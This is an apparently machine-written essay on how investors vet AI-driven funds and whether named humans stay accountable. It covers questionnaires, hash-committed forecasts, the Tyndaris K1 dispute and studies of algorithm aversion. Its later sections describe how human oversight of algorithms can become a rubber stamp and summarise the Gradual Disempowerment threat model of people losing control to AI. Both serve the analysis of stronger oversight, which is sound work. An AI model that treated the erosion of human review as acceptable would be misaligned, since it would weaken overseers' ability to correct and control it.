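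The allocator has equally good reasons to examine the method. A good track record may be luck. If 200 managers with no skill each trade for five years, the best of them will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, and that manager is the one most likely to be raising money. The fund may also be taking a risk that its record doesn't show. Of funds that sell insurance against market crashes and have a 1 in 120 chance of a ruinous loss each month, about 61% will get through five years without one. Or the fund may be a fraud. Law360's *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* reports on a man who faced criminal restitution as well as the SEC's claim, and the SEC has fined other firms for advertising AI they didn't have.

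Confirming that the assets exist will catch many frauds but won't show whether the returns came from luck, so an allocator needs several kinds of check. Allocators usually start with the cheapest.

### The questionnaire

Most investigations begin with a due diligence questionnaire, a long list of standard questions about the firm, its staff, controls and strategy. The best-known templates come from the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), the hedge fund industry's trade body. AIMA has issued them for nearly 30 years, according to its *Due Diligence Questionnaires*. The 2019 edition included a separate module on models and systematic trading.

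In March 2025, AIMA released a trial version of a new edition of its questionnaire, with a table matching the old questions to the new ones and a video on how to carry over old answers (AIMA, 2025). It planned to publish the final version in the last quarter of that year. Reusing answers saves managers a lot of work, but a reply about models may date from before the firm used machine learning. The allocator should ask when the manager last rewrote each answer.

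CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026) gives a shorter, nine-point list specific to AI, drawn from a March 2026 meeting of investment professionals in Britain. Its suggestions include asking which steps AI handles and which people handle, how long a new AI process ran in parallel with the old one before the firm relied on it, and what would have counted as a failure. It also suggests comparing what the firm spends on data with what it spends on models. One speaker, a former risk officer, said that a chief executive will readily sign a $10 million cheque for an AI system, but that money to clean the underlying data is harder to get.

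None of the nine points requires the manager to explain a particular position. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, took a similar view. He judged a firm's set-up and research capacity because, he said, "We can't judge the codes," according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019).

Consultants now also review AI in the operational part of their work. The investment consultant Cambridge Associates, in *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026), describes checking whether a manager's AI policies and controls adequately protect proprietary and confidential information. The check is sensible, but a manager could pass it with a forecasting model that doesn't work.

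CFA Institute reports that Simon Legrand-Green, who rates systematic strategies at the consultancy WTW, finds that the AI he sees in live use mostly improves peripheral parts of the process rather than replacing all of it. The tools that managers are comfortable running have bounded inputs, observable outputs, human checkpoints and measurable performance. A manager who claims to run a fully autonomous fund is therefore making an unusual claim, and the allocator should ask for more evidence.

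### Ten questions for the people who build the models

An interview answer is useful only if a weak manager would struggle to give it. Suppose an allocator thinks 30% of the managers it meets are sound. If 80% of sound managers and 70% of weak ones can describe their research process convincingly, hearing a convincing description raises the probability that a manager is sound from 30% to only 33%. If 60% of sound managers but 15% of weak ones can produce a dated note on why they retired a model, seeing the note raises the probability from 30% to 63%.

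The best questions are therefore about a specific past event or a number, and the manager can answer these ten without revealing a signal.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model did you retire last, and why? | A date, the test it failed, and what it cost to run it too long | "We improve our models all the time" |
| 2. What result would make you stop the current one? | A number and a named decision-maker, both written down before launch | "We would look at all the circumstances" |
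| 3. How many ideas did you test to find these signals? | A count from the research log, failures included | A list of the signals that worked |
| 4. How do live returns compare with the backtest? | A figure for each model since its launch date | One smooth chart that doesn't mark where live trading began |
| 5. Who sets the position limits and stop-losses? | The same answer from the researcher, the trader and the contract | "The AI handles that" |
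| 6. What was your last error in data or code? | A recent small one, with its cost and the date clients heard | "We haven't had any" |
| 7. When did someone last override the model? | A log that includes the overrides that lost money | A story about one that made money |
| 8. Who can change a live model, and who would notice? | An approver who didn't write the change, and a record of the latest one | "Only our founder, and we trust him" |
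| 9. How much money can the strategy manage? | An estimate from the fund's own trading costs | "It scales very well" |
| 10. What if your language-model supplier withdraws the version you use? | A replacement, and the date of the last test with it | "They are a very large company" |

Some bad answers sound more reassuring than good ones. For example, a firm that says it has found no errors in its code probably hasn't looked very hard. A weak manager can also rehearse answers to any published list of questions, so the allocator should ask to see the document behind each answer and interview a researcher and a trader separately.

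### Checks on code, data and assets

On a visit, the allocator can pick one position from the previous day's portfolio and ask staff to trace it back through the order, the optimiser's output and the forecast to the data. Staff can cover the names of the features. The allocator checks whether the files exist, whether their timestamps are earlier than the trade, and whether someone other than the author approved the version that ran. For another quick test, the allocator can have someone enter a share price 100 times too high into a test copy of the system and see whether the system rejects it.

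The next step is to confirm that the fund's assets exist. A *custodian* is a bank or broker that holds the assets, and an *administrator* is an outside company that values them and records who owns the fund. The allocator should contact both directly, using contact details that didn't come from the manager. It should ask the custodian what it holds, and ask the administrator which prices it obtained itself and which the manager supplied. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in 2008, told investors little about his method, and his own firm held the accounts and printed the statements.

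The returns are worth analysing only after that, because a false record will produce a false analysis. Besides regressing returns on known factors, the analyst should check whether each month's return resembles the previous month's. Suppose a fund's true monthly returns are unrelated to one another, and the manager reports half of each return in the month it occurs and half in the next. The average return stays the same, but the reported volatility falls by 29%, which raises the Sharpe ratio by 41%. The reported returns of consecutive months will have a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation like that needs an explanation in a fund that holds large, easily traded shares, but it may come from honest, slow valuation if the assets have no daily market price.

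### Verifying without disclosure

A manager can prove a good deal about a strategy without handing over the formula.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Separately managed account with daily holdings | That the assets exist, what the account held and how much it borrowed | Why it held them, or whether other accounts got better trades |
| Third-party risk report | Exposures, borrowing and overlap with the allocator's other managers | Risks missing from the provider's model, or positions opened and closed between reports |
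| Time-stamped forecasts | That the manager made the forecast before the outcome | That the fund traded on it, or that it pays after costs |
| Replay of chosen trades | That the stored model produces the trades the fund made | That the model will keep working |

In a *separately managed account*, the allocator owns the assets, keeps them with its own custodian and gives the manager only permission to trade. The allocator can withdraw that permission the same day, so this type of account offers the strongest protection against theft. Managers usually offer such accounts only to large clients, partly because daily holdings can reveal the method.

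How much a fund's holdings reveal about its method depends on the model. Suppose a fund holds 500 stocks in proportion to the output of a linear formula with 200 features, and the allocator has the same features. One day's holdings give 500 equations for 200 unknown weights, so an ordinary regression recovers the whole formula. An optimiser, trading limits and interactions between features make this far harder. It is therefore harder for an allocator to infer a neural network from the holdings than to infer a simple formula. In either case, someone could still copy the trades without understanding them. Disclosing the holdings a few weeks late reduces that risk, but the allocator then sees old exposures.

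A *third-party risk report* gives the allocator totals, such as exposure to each factor and industry, without showing individual holdings. A specialist company receives the positions and calculates the totals. The positions should come from the administrator or the fund's brokers, so that the report's reliability doesn't depend on the manager.

*Time-stamped forecasts* rely on a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code:

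1. Each morning the manager saves the day's forecasts in a file, together with a long random number, and sends the allocator the file's code.
2. The allocator can't work out the forecasts from the code. The random number also stops it from guessing some forecasts and testing the guess.
3. Months later the manager gives the file to the allocator or to an independent expert, who computes the code again. If anyone has altered even one forecast, the codes won't match.

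The agreement must allow only one file a day and require the manager to open every one. Otherwise, a manager could send codes for 50 different files each morning and later open only the luckiest one. Time stamps rule out hindsight, but the allocator may still need several years of forecasts to tell skill from luck.

In a *replay*, the manager first hands over codes for all its stored files, and the allocator then chooses which trades to test. An independent expert reruns them under a confidentiality agreement and reports only whether the results match. If 5% of the fund's trades didn't come from the model, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The expert should also change some inputs and see whether the output changes, because a program that just listed the old trades would pass the basic test.

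Language models make the replay harder because the same prompt can produce a different output each time. CFA Institute notes that its ethical code requires a reasonable basis for any recommendation, and that firms used to show they had one by reproducing their results. It now asks them to disclose how they used AI and how they validated the output. The expert could use the language model's stored output to replay every later step, then run the model many times on the same prompt to see how often it gives the same answer.

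### The dispute over K1

A London court case shows what an allocator can miss before investing. In March 2017 Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, met Raffaele Costa of the investment manager Tyndaris over lunch in Dubai. Costa described a fund that would use AI to manage money without human involvement. Its system, K1, came from the Austrian company 42.cx and was meant to read news and social media, judge investors' mood and predict American share-index futures. Over the following months Costa showed Li simulations with double-digit returns, according to a Bloomberg account based on court filings and carried by Insurance Journal.

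Li's company, MMWWVWM Limited (VWM), hired Tyndaris to run an account using K1, and trading began in December 2017. The account reached $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's cash and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 generated an order to buy $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. The index fell after unexpectedly high inflation figures, and the fall triggered a *stop-loss*, an instruction to sell once a loss reaches a set level, here 1.4%. The account lost $20.5 million, and the index recovered within hours. Because the position was six times Li's own cash, the 1.4% move cost him about 8% of that cash. VWM lost about $22 million in total and told Tyndaris to stop trading.

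Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The two sides disagreed on several basic facts:

- Li claimed he was told that K1 would use "deep-learning capability" to set the stop-loss each day. Costa denied this and claimed he had told Li that people would set it.
- Li claimed he had expected trades at the best moments of the day. K1 made at most one trade, in the morning. Costa's lawyers replied that he had described more frequent trading as a later ambition.
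- Li's lawyers argued that Costa had exaggerated the technicians' qualifications, for example by linking them to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The founder of 42.cx, Daniel Mattes, told Bloomberg that none of his scientific advisers had worked on it.
- Both sides disputed how thorough the backtests were. Tyndaris also denied having overstated K1's abilities and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

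Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who had reviewed the parties' pleadings, lists the issues for trial. They include what Tyndaris had said about K1, how the firm had tested the system, whether it had the expertise to run K1, and whether it had acted as a prudent manager. The judge could have decided most of these without knowing why K1 predicted that the index would rise on 14 February.

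The trial was due in mid-2020 unless the parties settled, and no judgment on the merits appears to have followed. English courts have had few chances to consider such questions since. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which introduces the statement, reports that few cases on the subject have reached the courts.

Question 5 in the table would have addressed the most costly disagreement. Mattes said that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses and only produced signals about investors' mood, which Tyndaris could use as it chose. If he is right, Li would have learned from one call to 42.cx before investing that other people were making important decisions. Li could also have asked for the daily records of K1's live testing and had the contract state who would set the stop-loss.

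### How investors react to algorithms and to explanations

Allocators and their clients are also subject to biases about machines. The best known is *algorithm aversion*. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people penalise an algorithm for mistakes they forgive in a human. Later findings are mixed. Some studies found that people prefer algorithmic advice, or resist it less when they keep some control over the decision.

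*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) tested the effects of both visible errors and explanations. In the study, 449 Americans ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days, with real money at stake. Each day a player chose how many cups to make, saw an adviser's number and could switch to it. Everyone received advice of the same quality, but the sentence attached to it differed. One group read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. Another read that the recommendation came from years of data on lemonade stands. A third group read that same sentence and what other data the algorithm used, while a fourth read it with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added. A fifth group believed that the adviser was a human expert.

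The advice was perfect for several days, but on day 7 it recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, use of the unexplained algorithm fell by 41%, compared with 16% in the group that saw the list of data and 21% in the group that saw the certainty figure. Players could tell from the certainty figure that the advice would occasionally fail. The list of data gave no indication of whether the next day's advice would be right, yet the group that saw it had the smallest fall. Both differences from the unexplained algorithm were only just statistically significant.

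Explanations also made players willing to pay more for algorithmic advice. At the end of the game, they offered an average of 1.8 coins for advice with any of the explanations and 1.0 coin for advice without one. A coin was worth only two cents, so a pension fund's board may well behave differently.

The researchers found no initial aversion to the algorithm. About 57% of players followed the first piece of advice, whether it came from the human expert or the unexplained algorithm. The algorithm was well ahead by day 7, but after the error both were back at about 55%. The algorithm therefore lost more users than the human did after one bad day, which is at least consistent with what Dietvorst found.

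Explanations made no detectable difference in a more realistic experiment without a visible error. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio written by AI and could revise their first choice. Half also read a short paragraph giving reasons for the AI's portfolio.

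Four-fifths of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the portfolio they happened to see, typically about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to participants' final choices. The advice changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. The paragraph of reasons didn't detectably change how far they followed the advice.

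The two experiments are compatible if explanations matter mainly after something goes wrong. In that case, managers have a commercial reason to explain a loss even when the explanation contains no information. An allocator who feels reassured should check what the explanation ruled out.

Past returns can mislead investors even more easily. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which many people copied the most successful investors, whose success came mainly from luck and taking large risks. In the paper's own experiment, far fewer people chose the highest earners once they could also see how good each expert's decisions had been. An investment committee could apply this result by reading the answers to the ten questions before seeing the fund's returns. The paper also found that people delegate partly to shift blame, and it cites a study in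 which investors delegated to an algorithm more often than to human experts.

Evidence from real accounts mostly concerns automated advice for savers. Choi and colleagues cite one study in which such advice led members of employee savings plans to pay more attention and trade more, and another in which it improved diversification. Withdrawals from secretive funds are harder to interpret. Renaissance's clients pulled money out after losses in 2020, but clients also leave human managers who lose money. Testing whether investors react more strongly to losses made by algorithms would require comparing withdrawals from quantitative and human-run funds after losses of the same size.

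## Whether a named human is still accountable

In the K1 dispute, both sides knew which firm ran Li's account but disagreed about whether a person or the machine was supposed to set the stop-loss. Many funds name a portfolio manager in their documents, but when a model picks the positions, a client may learn very little from the name about who is in charge.

### Paying, giving reasons and deciding

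Accountability combines *liability* (who pays when something goes wrong), *answerability* (who can give reasons for it), and *control* (who could have changed it). A manager who picks shares personally usually has some of each, so clients rarely need to separate them.

When a model chooses the positions, a firm can be liable for a trade that its named manager can't explain and couldn't have stopped. Suppose the fund's short position in electricity company A loses money after a takeover bid. The firm is still legally responsible for its algorithms, whether or not anyone there understands them, and the manager's title and the firm's insurance policy are the same as when she picked the shares herself. But her only reason for the position may be that the model chose it, and if the orders went out automatically at the opening, she couldn't have stopped the trade.

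Liability alone gives clients limited protection. They bear ordinary market losses themselves and can usually recover money only by showing that someone broke the contract, misled them or was careless. If nobody can say why the fund held a position, it is hard to show that holding it was careless. One person also can't cover a large loss. Barr Rosenberg's fine was about 1% of what the hidden error had cost his firm's clients.

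### How accountability could become a formality

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can be morally responsible or liable for what it does, because neither can predict its future behaviour, even in principle. People have traditionally held one or the other responsible for a machine's behaviour. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, which leaves harm that nobody can rightly be held responsible for.

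The argument seems to overstate how much someone must be able to predict to be accountable. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite, but is still to blame for letting it loose in a playground. Knowing the range of possible outcomes can be enough, and a fund can set much of that range itself. With a 5% cap on each company, the collapse of any one company costs the fund at most 5%, whatever the neural network forecast. Matthias's responsibility gap is wider where nobody knows the range, for example when a fund borrows heavily to run a model that nobody has tested on a market crash.

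Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about a different injustice, in which a person who had little control gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises a *moral* crumple zone as one that protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an example. Software governs almost everything a modern aircraft does in the air, but American regulations hold the pilots legally responsible.

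One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew that had been watching instruments had only minutes to work out what was wrong. A portfolio manager who normally just watches a model would be in a similar position when it failed.

The American cases on investment models don't fit this pattern well. The SEC fined Rosenberg and the former chief investment officer of Transamerica, both senior people who had real choices. But regulators' cases are only the public part, because a firm can dismiss the trader who clicked "approve" without anyone outside hearing of it.

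Rules that require human oversight may make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found evidence that people are unable to provide the oversight required. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer makes an algorithm look safe without fixing it. One practical reason people fail at this oversight is that they have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticises current American proposals on similar grounds.

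Green writes about government algorithms, which affect people who never chose them. A fund's clients did choose the fund, but perhaps partly because they were told something like "an experienced manager reviews every trade". If the review catches nothing, that claim has helped sell a model that clients might otherwise have questioned.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without anyone deciding to remove them or any AI system seizing power. They argue that societies have mostly served human interests partly because they needed human work and judgement to function. As AI replaces both, the pressure to serve those interests weakens. Firms that insist on strict oversight become less competitive than firms that hand more decisions to AI, and the work becomes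 too fast, large and complex for people to check. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in others, because companies that gain from automation can use their money to influence policy.

In a fund, the manager might start by choosing 50 shares from a list of 200 that the model ranks highly. A review finds that the model's own top 50 would have done better, so the manager now approves the model's choices and changes a few. Another review finds that the changes cost money, so the firm requires a written case for each one. Later, as the number of trades grows, the firm treats the manager's silence as approval. Evidence supports every step, and the prospectus still names the same manager.

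*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the wider forecast, criticising the mechanisms behind it and pointing out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The competitive pressure among funds may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because returns are noisy. In the earlier comparison of a readable strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a black box with 0.6, the black box has only about a 71% chance of being ahead after three years. A fund that keeps real oversight could therefore win clients for a long time even if oversight slightly lowers its returns. Cost pressure is more immediate, because cutting two reviewers saves money in the first year.

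### What trading staff understand about their own models

Much of the field evidence comes from a group of sociologists that started at Copenhagen Business School. Their papers appear to draw on overlapping interviews, so they are closer to one large study than to several independent ones.

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges and regulators, including 45 with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. Hansen and Borch concluded that machine-learning models reduce uncertainty about markets but add uncertainty about the models themselves, because often nobody can explain how a neural network reached its prediction. A quant at an American hedge fund said that with ten or more layers "you cannot keep track". A software developer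 who had worked at a Chicago trading firm compared the results of its machine-learning strategies to a coin toss.

People often refused models they didn't understand. At a large British hedge fund, a team built a model that one member called "the best we had ever done". It performed well in ten years of backtests, but senior management wouldn't trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Traders and portfolio managers were generally uncomfortable with models they couldn't follow, except at a smaller number of firms that had committed entirely to complex ones. Managers who could turn down a model that looked profitable clearly had control. The interviews ended in 2020, however, and some firms, including AQR, have since become more willing to trade on patterns they can't explain.

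Hansen (2020), in *The virtue of simplicity*, found that quants felt they understood a model when they grasped its basic logic and could interpret its output, even if they couldn't account for every detail. They preferred simple models partly because these are easier to control. But Hansen also saw commercial pressure limit the care people took. When someone at a 2018 London conference asked a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank why his team had run so few tests on its model, he replied, "because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

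The gaps in understanding add up along the chain of command. Hansen and Borch draw on the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who noted that people who receive a conclusion without the evidence can only judge how far to trust its source. A board relies on the risk committee in this way, and the committee relies on the developers. With an older model, someone at the end of the chain could give the reason for the output, but with a deep network even the developer may be taking it on trust.

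Some firms try to explain their own models' predictions. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one trading firm's efforts to do this for its neural network. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), Borch's later book draws on more than 200 interviews and describes trading systems that are becoming harder for even their designers to understand.

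### Answering for the system instead of the trade

The opposing argument is that people can answer for how they designed and tested a model, what limits they set, and when they stopped it, even if they can't give a reason for each trade. Many people already accept this in medicine. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because trials showed that it helps similar patients. The manufacturer answers for the trials and the warnings, and for withdrawing the drug if it proves dangerous.

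*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a firm that worked this way, Tyler Capital in London, which ran a machine-learning system on a computer next to an American exchange. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to watch the system. The system could still trade normally, and nothing suggests it was losing money. The head of trading tried a manual monitoring tool from the exchange, decided it was too slow, and used the *kill switch*, which cancels all a firm's outstanding orders. Afterwards the staff wrote an incident report and reviewed how well they had responded.

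In autumn 2018 the firm also hired an American law firm to test whether it could defend its conduct. Together they simulated a disaster in which several strategies combined to build up huge positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was down. Staff had to loosen some of the firm's controls to make this possible. The lawyers then held a mock litigation and questioned the firm as a regulator would. They concluded that its protections were extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring procedures. Staff could answer questions about tests, limits and monitoring from records, without reconstructing why the network placed any particular order.

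Readable code doesn't guarantee this kind of control. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital accidentally activated old code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nothing in Min and Borch's account suggests that machine learning was involved. Engineers could have explained every order afterwards, but nobody stopped the system in time.

Tyler Capital, which Min and Borch say went further than the other firms they met, still took almost 30 minutes to use its kill switch. Stopping can also do harm. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, many firms' systems withdrew automatically because their data looked unreliable. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but together the withdrawals left fewer buyers and probably deepened the fall. If a fund holds shares for months, cancelling its orders leaves the whole portfolio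 in place, so the person who stops the model must also decide what to do with the positions.

The comparison with medicine is also weak because a drug trial can follow thousands of patients, while a fund has only one track record, and it may take decades to tell skill from luck. "We hold it because this model's choices have done well" is a real reason, but usually a much weaker one than a doctor's reliance on trial results.

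Some limits also require the firm to know what the model is doing. In ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, Borch warns that a self-learning algorithm could find a profitable strategy that is unethical or illegal, and that the right controls are hard to define when nobody knows why it trades. A firm can cap position sizes without that knowledge, but a rule against market manipulation is harder to enforce because the firm first has to recognise the manipulation.

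### Human managers' reasons

A defender of black boxes can also reply that human managers don't really know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

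In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

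Professional investors also make decisions that their reasons may not explain. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2021) studied 783 institutional portfolios, averaging $573 million, and 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016. They compared each sale with selling a randomly chosen holding that the manager hadn't traded that day, and each purchase with buying more of a randomly chosen holding.

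| Decision | Result compared with a random choice, per year |
|---|---|
| Purchases | More than 1 percentage point better |
| Sales | 0.8 percentage points worse |

The managers could sell well. On days when companies announced their earnings, managers' sales did more than 1.5 percentage points a year better than on other days, and beat random selling. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers focused on buying and used a shortcut to decide what to sell. Managers sold their best and worst performers at rates more than 50% higher than they sold shares that had done only slightly well or badly. One manager told the researchers that selling was "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea".

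A person was responsible for each of those 2 million sales. A client who asked about one would probably have been told something about the company, not that the stock's return had stood out on the manager's screen. Random selling is harder to beat than it sounds, because it leaves the portfolio full of shares that a skilled buyer picked. Still, having a person to ask didn't prevent a costly habit across hundreds of portfolios.

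This evidence lowers the standard that a model has to meet, but the comparison between managers and models fails in several ways. Choosing between stockings or faces is quick and trivial. An investment memo sets out the case for a purchase beforehand, and colleagues can challenge its facts even if it omits the author's deeper motives. The managers also thought about their purchases, which beat random ones.

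Managers who give reasons for a position also commit themselves to acting consistently with those reasons. If a manager says "I bought it because margins are improving" and then does nothing when margins fall, the client has grounds to complain. A model makes no such commitment, and the reasons a language model states may have little to do with its decision.

Funds with similar models could also all be wrong about the same shares on the same day. By contrast, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found almost no correlation between the shares that different human managers sold, so if a pension fund employs ten of them, their mistakes would partly cancel out.

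A model is easier to examine than a portfolio manager in one respect. If the firm has kept the files, it can rerun the model with one input changed, which it can't do with a manager's memory of a past decision. A firm that never runs such tests gives up this advantage, and it still can't cross-examine the model as it could a manager.

### Whether overriding the model helps

Control matters more if people use it well, and research outside investment gives mixed results on whether they do. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand at four companies where planners could adjust a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most and small ones often made forecasts worse, probably because people make a large change when they know something specific and a small one when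 they are just tinkering. Increases were much less likely to help than reductions, which suggests that planners were optimistic.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to recommend job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner.

In 2012 the American investor Joel Greenblatt published a comparison of two groups of clients at his own firm. One group let the firm follow a stock-picking formula automatically, and the other chose shares from the formula's list. Over two years the automatic accounts gained about 84% and the self-managed ones about 59%, because their owners avoided shares with bad news and sold after losses. The result fits the other studies but would be weak evidence on its own, because the clients had picked their own group, most weren't professionals, and Greenblatt was selling the formula.

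Good public evidence on overrides by professional quantitative managers is scarce. Renaissance's two crises support opposite conclusions, and firms that keep override logs rarely publish them. The other studies suggest that an override is most likely to help when a person knows a fact that is missing from the model's data, such as a takeover bid announced overnight, and most likely to hurt when the person just dislikes the trade.

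A good overseer may refuse very little, so a low number of refusals doesn't show whether an overseer reads every case or none.

### A test for real control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a more useful standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They give two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
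- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may justly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action or know the reason for each one. A person who clicks "approve" may still meet neither condition.

Larch and Rowan are two imaginary funds that use the same neural network. Both tell clients that a named manager oversees trading and can refuse any trade. The table shows how this works in practice.

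| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Trades the manager sees each morning | 12 that software flags, out of 900 | All 900 |
| Time before the orders go out | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Information about each trade | Main drivers of the forecast, what the optimiser did, recent news | Company name and size |
| If the manager does nothing | The flagged trade waits | The trade goes ahead |
| Who else must agree to a refusal | Nobody | Head of research |
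| Refusals last year | 31 | 0 |
| Planted errors caught | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Larch's manager has seven and a half minutes for each flagged trade, and Rowan's has two seconds. One morning the software flags a large purchase at both funds. Larch's manager sees that more than half of the forecast comes from the company's reported profits, and that the company's auditor resigned overnight. She refuses the trade and writes down why. She doesn't understand the whole network, but she knows one of its inputs is probably wrong, and a colleague can check her reason. Rowan's manager sees only a name and a number before the order goes out.

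The last row of the table is the most informative. Several times a year, a compliance officer adds faulty trades to a test copy of the approval screen without telling the manager which days. A faulty trade might be an order 100 times too large, or one for a share that a client's contract forbids. An error that Larch's software fails to flag counts as a miss. The officer also adds sound trades, because otherwise a manager could pass by refusing everything. Larch's score of 70% is based on only 20 errors, so it has a standard error of about 10 points, but that is precise enough to tell the two funds apart. The test also provides a little of the evidence that Green found missing from oversight policies, that people can do the job.

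Rowan does better on tracking than the table suggests. If a client bans tobacco companies, Rowan's head of research adds them to a list in the optimiser, and the fund sells them. Its trading responds to any reason that someone has turned into code, but not to the auditor's resignation, which nobody had foreseen. Larch responds to both kinds of reason, but only if the software flags the trade, so it should tell clients that its manager looks at about 1% of trades.

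Larch's manager seems to satisfy the tracing condition. She helped validate the model, knows how it behaved in its worst months, and accepts that clients will hold her responsible. Rowan's named manager knows little about the model, but Rowan's head of research understands it and can change its limits or switch it off. The head of research may therefore satisfy the condition, but Rowan's documents name the manager. After a large loss, the manager would be the crumple zone, taking the blame for a model that the head of research controls.

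Rowan could easily fix part of this by naming the head of research as the accountable person and no longer telling clients that a manager can refuse any trade. Giving the current manager real control would be harder, because he would need fewer trades to review, more time and information for each, and the power to refuse one without asking the person who built the model.
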